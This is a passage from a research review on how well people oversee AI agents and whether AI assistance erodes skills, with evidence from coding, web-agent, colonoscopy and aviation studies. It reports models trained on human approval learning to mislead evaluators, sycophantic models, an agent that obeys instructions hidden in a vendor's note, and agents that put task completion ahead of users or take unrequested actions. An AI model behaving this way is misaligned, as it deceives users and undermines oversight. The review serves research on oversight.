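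By these figures, a chatbot that was right on more than three questions in eight would have raised people's average score, if the two effects stayed the same size. Consulting it could be a good policy for someone who only wants answers. Overruling only a fifth of faulty answers is poor supervision, but it is not clearly worse than older results. Students in Skitka's research in the 1990s followed about 65% of their aid's wrong instructions, so the new term may describe a familiar error in a new setting. The chatbot experiments compare people answering with and without a chatbot, which shows reliance on it rather than a lasting change in how people reason.

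Doctors do not always defer to AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Doctors who had adopted the model's answers would therefore have done far better. In other studies in the review, people reading medical images became much less accurate when AI suggestions were wrong, and erroneous advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. Sánchez treats this evidence of harm as provisional because it comes from single studies or from designs with important limits.

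### Systems trained to win approval

In the experiments above, researchers decided when the system would be wrong or what it would learn from. Training a system on human approval can also make its errors more convincing. Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people approve of, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave evaluators a few minutes to judge answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems. The training did not improve the model's performance on these tasks, but evaluators accepted more of its wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

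Like supervisors, these evaluators had to decide whether the work was correct. The experiment changed the model's outputs, not the evaluators, so they could miss more errors simply because the errors had become harder to see, without any loss of attention or skill. An employer whose reviewers missed more faults after a model update could easily mistake this effect for a decline in the reviewers.

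*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, Science, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter their users. As *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises the work, sycophantic responses are common across leading models and can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others, while increasing their trust in the model and dependence on it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an analysis of real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs or actions became less well aligned with reality, although the users rated those conversations favourably. If people approve of agreement, training models on that approval will tend to make the models agree more.

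Cheng and colleagues studied people's disputes with one another, so their work does not measure fault detection. It does point to the risk that a sycophantic system makes people surer of their own view, which differs from anchoring, where they move towards the system's view. Suppose the developer sees the missing records and asks the agent, "Those were just duplicates, weren't they?" If the agent agrees because she seems to expect it, she may take its answer as independent confirmation of her assumption. She would then be most likely to miss the faults that began with her own instructions.

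## Experiments with people overseeing AI agents

In several recent experiments, participants take the developer's role, approving an agent's actions while it works or checking what it has produced. Most of these experiments measure how many faults people catch, but only a few can show whether people catch fewer as they go on.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic ran the largest controlled experiment of this kind before making its automatic classifier the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

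Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked, presumably because some dangerous commands are harder for anyone to recognise. If either could have vetoed a command, the pair would have stopped 943, just six more than the classifier alone, and missed 110.

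Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product, and it did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that figure, we can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones, because a tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would have done as well as these testers did on average.

The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own projects, and someone who sees a destructive command in a temporary test environment may reasonably think there is nothing valuable to destroy. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

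People who expect threats seem to catch far more of them. The scalex.dev blog post *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands were threats, and the average player caught about two thirds of them. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as deleting everything on the computer.

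Players did much worse when the command itself didn't show the danger. The threat they missed most often, 64.7% of the time, was a request to run a script with an innocent name. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside server. At step 38 of the migration, the developer gets a similar request to run a clean-up script whose name does not mention backups.

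The players also blocked many safe commands. They refused a routine command to clear out old build files 45% of the time. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The game is not a controlled study, and its players chose to take part. Still, players missed about one in eight of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers missed six in seven of theirs, so many of the testers could probably have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it.

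### Checking finished work

Some faults are visible only in the agent's output. *Looks Fine to Me* began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. Several said they realised they had stopped checking only when they saw a failure. One described being "snapped" out of it after an AI system cited a nonexistent article.

The researchers then asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code with a visible failure for the third. A visible failure caused an automatic check to fail, and a comment explained the problem. Silent defects passed the check. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

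Participants readily noticed the visible failures but found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the mistake, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refund task, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

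The next table divides the 43 unresolved defects by how far the participant got.

| How far the participant got | Defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that was not the actual defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it properly | 4 |

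When participants failed, they had often checked without working out what might be wrong, and few had done nothing. Working that out takes knowledge of programming. Participants who rated themselves beginners in Python resolved 17% of silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This supports Bainbridge's premise that a good monitor needs the skill to do the work, but it doesn't show that using an agent erodes that skill.

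People checking a web agent missed similar errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran tasks with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows the user its steps and screenshots.

One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the correct answer.

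Neither study included a group that did the same work without an agent, and programmers also miss mistakes in code they write themselves. These results therefore show how often people miss an agent's errors, but not that working with an agent made those people worse at finding errors.

### Feeling careful and being careful

*Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check it, such as reading the code or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they find the fault and correct it. A developer could feel sure about a migration and run several tests, yet miss that it merges the accounts of customers who share an email address, because every test used customers with separate addresses.

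Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of their success. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to resolve, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded. Their confidence stayed high in the second round even though the researchers had shown them their results from the first.

Participants had a better sense of how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen of them caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher (out of five) for the one they caught. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. But fixing a defect also takes time, so the extra minutes don't show that longer checking led to the discovery.

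A better display can make people more confident without helping them find more errors. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the agent's usual list of steps with a new design that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant steps. Participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong, and could browse the web to check them.

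| | Usual list of steps | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the study's reported percentages and confidence scores. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but only because participants stopped rejecting correct answers. They found errors faster with the new design, but the study had so few participants that the difference could be due to chance.

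The confidence scores are more worrying. With the usual display, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than a right one. With the new design, they were about equally sure of both, so low confidence would no longer have prompted them to look again. One possible cause is that the design marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's own record said so, even if that record was wrong. The operator was checking the agent's work against the agent's account of it, as with the summaries in the forty-step run.

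### What the operator can see

A person may also approve a bad action because the screen does not show what makes it bad. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, and only the earlier steps show that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

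Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
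| The same facts, organised around the consequence of the action | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Refusals of unsafe requests rose by 31 percentage points between the first interface and the last, while refusals of safe ones rose by six. People became better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Most of the improvement came from simply showing the relevant facts. Organising them around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per interface, the difference from the plain log could be due to chance.

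The extra information takes time to read. At these median speeds, the developer in the forty-step run would spend six and a half minutes on her 24 requests with the short descriptions and more than fifteen minutes, about half the length of the run, with the full log. The consequence statements in the experiment were always correct, but in practice a monitor would have to produce them. When Hossain and colleagues tested that monitor, it missed seven of 120 violations and gave no clear result on another six.

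Summaries of an agent's process can also reassure people too much. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited text summary and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. But the three summaries were used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

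Supervision can still protect people from an agent's mistakes. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as a box worded so that users agree to advertising by mistake. The agents often failed to recognise these designs, and even when they did, they tended to put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user. People who could watch the agent and take over avoided more of the manipulation than the agent did alone, but some manipulative designs still worked. The supervisors had a heavier mental load and focused so narrowly on parts of the screen that they missed others.

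### Rules people set in advance

Baum and colleagues' proposal to have operators make decisions before the run assumes that they will do so when asked. Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a simple version of the proposal with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's instructions required eleven of these actions. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the instructions.

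One group approved or denied every action. It blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. One of the unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome, and 30 of the 34 people in the group allowed it. If that call were not counted as a fault, the group's blocking rate would be 68%.

Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. For each, they could let the assistant go ahead, require it to ask first or forbid the action. This group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. Its members had chosen "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything. Even so, they felt about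 as much in control as the other participants.

The experiment doesn't show why participants approved so much. They may have assumed their rules had already removed the real dangers. Ting Yan also recruited some of this group later and did not assign them at random. Even so, most of these participants made less firm decisions than a developer who forbids all deletions for a week, and the result weakens the hope that ordinary users will settle difficult questions beforehand if a form invites them to.

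### Low detection and falling detection

The next table compares the studies that report a share of faults caught.

| Study | People | Task and fault | Share caught | What it shows about exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Approving commands, one of them clearly dangerous | 13.6% | About 17% early in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts |
| scalex.dev | Players in 40,000 runs of a game | Approving commands, a third of them threats | About 66% | Players improved at first, then got worse near the end |
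| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | Approving requests, half of them unsafe | 45% to 76% | Compares interfaces |
| Yan | 113 people outside the software industry | Approving an assistant's actions, 7 of 18 unrequested | 40% to 60% | Compares ways of giving permission |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | 36 programmers | Checking code with a silent defect | 39% | 28% in the first round, 51% in the second |
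| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 technology employees | Judging answers, half of them wrong | 54% | Compares displays |

The lowest rate comes from the experiment in which faults were rarest and nobody had told participants to expect one. In the other approval studies, between a third and a half of the requests were bad, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, as they are in ordinary work. A developer whose agent is nearly always right would therefore probably do worse than the higher rates in the table. But the studies also differ in their participants, faults and displays, so we can't tell from comparing them how much of the gap is due to rarity.

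*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* argues more broadly that controlled studies of AI oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, which leaves a gap between the research and what people do at work. In the table's experiments, for example, participants could not have lost customers' data by approving the wrong thing.

Only two of the studies offer evidence of a decline. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the command's position. Testers who reached the fiftieth prompt may be those who clicked through quickly from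 the start.

Even if exposure caused the whole decline, it would explain little of the poor overall result. If every tester had refused at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved 874. The early rate might itself reflect habits the testers had formed over years of approving routine prompts. The experiment can't test this because it had no group without such a history.

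The evidence of decline in the browser game is weaker. Players missed fewer threats after the first few commands and more towards the end, but time was running out by then, which could also have made them careless.

One of Yan's comparisons is a small test of whether the number of requests matters. In a third group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions automatically, so participants judged ten actions instead of 18, including all seven unrequested ones. If the extra requests had tired participants, this group should have done better, but it blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that judged everything. Eighteen requests in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

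In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants improved with exposure, resolving 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were about equally likely to make extra checks in both rounds, but in the second round these checks more often led them to recognise the defect. Between rounds, they had seen which of their solutions were wrong, and one participant said this made them suspect a trap. Operators need this kind of feedback to adapt.

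The effect of a visible failure may not last long without reminders. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. If this result is reliable, a single success was enough to make people relax. But the second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers treat it as suggestive.

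None of these experiments followed anyone beyond a short series of tasks. *Looks Fine to Me* comes closest to providing evidence about longer use. Participants who often delegated work to AI agents were neither better nor worse at resolving silent defects than those who seldom did. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Frequent users may also have started out as better programmers, which could hide a loss of skill since then.

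## Skill after the assistance is taken away

None of the experiments with agents lasted long enough for anyone to lose a skill. Researchers test for skill loss by letting people work with an AI system and then taking it away. They compare these people's unaided work with their own earlier work or with that of people who never had the system.

### Fractions and reading

Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three online experiments of this kind for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In the first two, people solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group access to GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 11 or 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone faced the same three final problems alone. The third experiment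 used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved by people who never had it | Skipped after AI help | Skipped by people who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

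All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone with GPT-5 could pass that test by copying. In total, they excluded 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so the people who remained in the comparison group were probably more skilled. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a pretest taken without AI, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to six.

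Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that people had become less persistent. Skipping can explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment, even if everyone who skipped would otherwise have answered correctly. The rest comes from wrong answers. Participants also received the same pay whatever they answered, so they had little reason to struggle with a hard fraction, and less reason to persist than a developer whose shop has gone offline.

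In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. But participants chose how to use the AI. The 37 who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, well above the 77% of the group that had no AI. The people who relied on it least may therefore have been better or more motivated from the start, although these groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly.

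### Puzzles with a price on help

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for requesting help with puzzles. They analysed results from 124 people, who had to put six objects in order according to five clues. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask for help, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object. Participants earned one point for each puzzle they solved. One group lost 0.1 points per request, another lost 0.18, and a third had no help.

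All three groups got better at the puzzles. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 with no help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The difference between the no-help and cheap-help groups passes only a lenient statistical test (one-sided p < 0.10). At the end, all the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle and the no-help group took 92. Slowness matters in supervision because an operator who reaches the right answer can still be too late to intervene.

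People who spent a larger share of the 20 minutes working alone before asking for help improved more. How often they asked did not predict improvement. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra minute of independent work was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. Participants also chose how long to work alone, so the association may partly reflect differences between the participants.

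Wu and colleagues also predicted people's final unaided performance from their performance in the middle phase. The predictions were too high for people who had used the help and too low for those who had not. An employer who judges a developer by the work she does with an agent could likewise overestimate what she can do without it.

### Learning a programming library

The third experiment is closest to the developer's work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

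According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, although four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second program and nobody with it did.

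The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant had run into more errors while programming and had to resolve them unaided, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. This part of the analysis was exploratory, as was a comparison of how people used the assistant. Twelve people relied on it heavily, either having it write the code or repeatedly asking it to fix or check theirs, and the average score for each of these patterns of use was below 40%. Twelve others asked about concepts or wanted the code explained, and the average for each of their patterns was 65% or more. Two of those twelve let the assistant write the code first and then questioned it until they understood the code. They averaged 86%, but two people are too few to justify recommending their method.

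Participants in online studies of this kind may use AI even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI did so anyway, and in the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did. For the main experiment, they changed the recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use AI on the final problems. If some did, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one, depending on which group cheated more.

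### Failing to learn and losing a skill

None of the three experiments demonstrates skill decay. Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned less than they might have, but they had no knowledge of Trio to lose. The puzzle solvers all improved, though by different amounts. Liu and colleagues' participants did know fractions beforehand, but a quarter of an hour is too short for adults to forget them. The participants with AI probably missed the practice that the others got from the earlier problems, or became less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that after people see a task finished in seconds, doing it themselves feels harder than before.

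A developer who wrote migrations by hand for ten years before using an agent could lose that skill, but some practice may bring it back. A colleague who has worked with an agent since the start of her career may never acquire it. Bainbridge reported the same concern about process plants. If AI mainly prevents people from learning skills, supervision could stay effective for years and then weaken as experienced staff retire.

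The effect on learning may outlast a single session. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor partly reduced the harm. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates still performed worse some time after completing coursework with AI.

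The evidence on calculators is more encouraging. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They suggest that generative AI might differ because it composes the answer as well as doing the arithmetic, but they call this a hypothesis. They also cite research on the loss of an existing ability, in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years. People with a poor sense of direction may use navigation more, which could explain part of the link.

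The essay-writing study that Mitchell and colleagues cite as evidence of reduced brain connectivity is weaker than either. It had 54 participants, and Margondai and colleagues note that other researchers have published a critique of its analysis and reporting.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The most discussed evidence on the loss of an established skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. An AI system can analyze the camera's video and mark suspected growths on the screen.

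Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system was on or off depending on the date, so doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

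Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%) before the system arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the system arrived (odds ratio 0.69). The data were reasonably consistent with odds ratios from 0.53 to 0.89 (the 95% interval).

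The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts, so the drop did not come from one unusual clinic. The study had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same winter, so anything else that changed at all four could have contributed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's review of AI in clinical reasoning, therefore classes the finding as a signal that needs confirmation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against attributing the whole decline to AI.

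Margondai and colleagues collect more specific criticisms. One is that the patients differed between the two periods. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. The raw figures give an odds ratio of about 0.73, so adjusting for patient differences made the apparent loss slightly larger. But the adjustment was crude, because it divided patients only into under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

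Another criticism is that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If the doctors hurried on days without AI, they would have found less even with their skills intact. That would still be bad for patients, but a minimum inspection time might fix it.

The critics also find a real loss of skill hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in other measures, but those measures are too imprecise to rule one out. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of a fifth that narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, but these are so rare that the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half. The figures are compatible with a loss confined to less dangerous growths, a broader loss, or no loss at all.

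If the decline is real, three months seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. The way they search could change faster. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less across the image when AI assisted them. They infer that endoscopists may wait for the system's markings instead of searching systematically. When the system is off, a doctor who has stopped searching the edges of the screen will miss what is there. That would be a problem of attention, and she might correct it quickly once she knew about it.

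Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on the system to spot growths may focus on exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the system is absent or misleading. The distinction is reasonable, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In reply to the letters, three of the study's researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

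They also pointed out that trials of AI in general may overstate how much it helps. If doctors who use AI on some days do worse on the days without it, the unaided half of a trial will be worse than ordinary practice.

### Colonoscopy in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

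| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all very experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided examinations | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Timing of the later examinations | On days without AI, while doctors used it on other days | After the clinic had taken the AI away |
| What counted as success | At least one adenoma or cancer, confirmed in the laboratory | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's own estimate |
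| Patients with inflammatory bowel disease | Excluded | Included |
| Experienced doctors' rate | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Inexperienced doctors' rate | Not studied | 31.9% to 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | Not studied | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Inexperienced doctors had found more while the AI was on (39.5%), but Pedersen and colleagues could not show that any of this gain lasted. They had expected it to last because the system might have taught the doctors what to look for.

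The intervals are consistent with a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and for inexperienced doctors, a ratio of 0.79 would mean a fall from 31.9% to about 27%. Either fall would be nearly as large as the six-point fall in Poland. The Norwegian data are evidence against a lasting loss as large as the central Polish estimate of 0.69, which lies outside both intervals. But the two studies do not clearly contradict each other. If the true odds ratio for experienced doctors were the same in both countries, a rough calculation suggests that chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time.

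The inexperienced group's result is harder to interpret because both the mix of doctors doing the examinations and the mix of patients changed. Three of the group's seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, and doctors with higher detection rates did most of the others. This is why the group's raw rate rose by over four points, while the odds ratio, which adjusts for the individual doctor, barely changed. The patients' median age also rose from 56 to 61, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 26% to 15%. Both changes would tend to raise the rate, because older patients had more polyps and patients with the disease had fewer.

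Pedersen and colleagues collected this information, but the odds ratios for the last phase are not adjusted for it. They included a factor in their fuller statistical model only if it showed some association with detection on its own, and they left out the change from the first phase to the last because it showed none. The results could therefore miss a modest loss of skill if patients in the last phase had more polyps to find than those in the first.

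We might also have expected inexperienced doctors to improve during the study, since their last phase came on average 17 months after their first. Without a group that trained for the same period and never used AI, we can't tell whether a flat result means AI did no harm or held back some normal improvement. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, did compare doctors trained with AI and doctors trained conventionally, and concluded that using AI early in training improved later colonoscopies. But they studied only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the result.

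Both colonoscopy studies could be right about what they measured. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. Doctors who alternate between working with and without AI may search less carefully on the days without it, and recover once it is permanently removed. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would not have detected a loss limited to small adenomas.

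Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to rely on the system. Their detection rate was slightly lower with it (26.7%) than before they had it, and some found its sound signal disturbing. If automation doesn't improve people's performance, removing it may not worsen their performance much, as with the nuclear plant operators in Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment.

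A third study fits the idea of a temporary effect less well. Pedersen and colleagues cite Okumura and colleagues, who followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found that their detection rate without it stayed steady. Those doctors, like the Polish ones, were still using AI for other examinations. But ordinary improvement over the three years could have offset a loss of skill.

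### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have supervised automation for far longer than endoscopists have. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, the pilots' manual skills were largely intact, but they were weaker at cognitive tasks such as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

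This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who put the deterioration of physical skill first. It is also more worrying for people who supervise software agents, because almost all of a developer's skill is cognitive. If the same pattern holds for developers, a developer would still be able to type the command to restore a backup long after she could no longer work out that she needed to.

However, Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, after years of flying with automation, and had no record of how well they had done the same tasks before. Some pilots might always have been better at handling the controls than at diagnosing failures. A single test therefore can't support the claim by Margondai and colleagues that automation degrades the cognitive skills.

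Later findings about manual skill also conflict. In their reply to letters about the Polish colonoscopy study, the three researchers cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual flying skill. The two results may be compatible, since a pilot can fly by hand less precisely than she once did and still land safely.

Such weaknesses can lead to accidents. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died. The French investigation authority, the BEA, found in its 2012 final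 report that the crew had never identified the stall, although a stall warning had sounded.

The investigators used the flight recorders to reconstruct the sequence almost second by second, with a realism that no laboratory experiment can match. They established that a trained crew can fail to understand a situation in the time available after a sudden handover. They could not establish that years of flying on autopilot had caused the failure, because they could not know what the same pilots would have done with more practice flying by hand. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and flown on safely, so the handover alone does not explain the outcome either.

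The BEA also found that the pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They may therefore never have learned part of the skill they appeared to have lost.

### From doing the task to supervising it

In all of these studies, people did a task themselves. That is the right test for handover, when the system fails and the operator has to finish the work. If a hospital's AI system goes down for a day, the hospital needs to know how many adenomas its doctors find without it, which is what the Polish study measured.

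Measuring operators' skill after the assistance is taken away is a less direct test of error detection, because detecting errors means noticing the system's mistakes while it is running. In colonoscopy, the two skills are closely related. A doctor must find for herself any adenoma that the system fails to mark, so if she searches less well unaided, she should miss more of the adenomas that the system misses.

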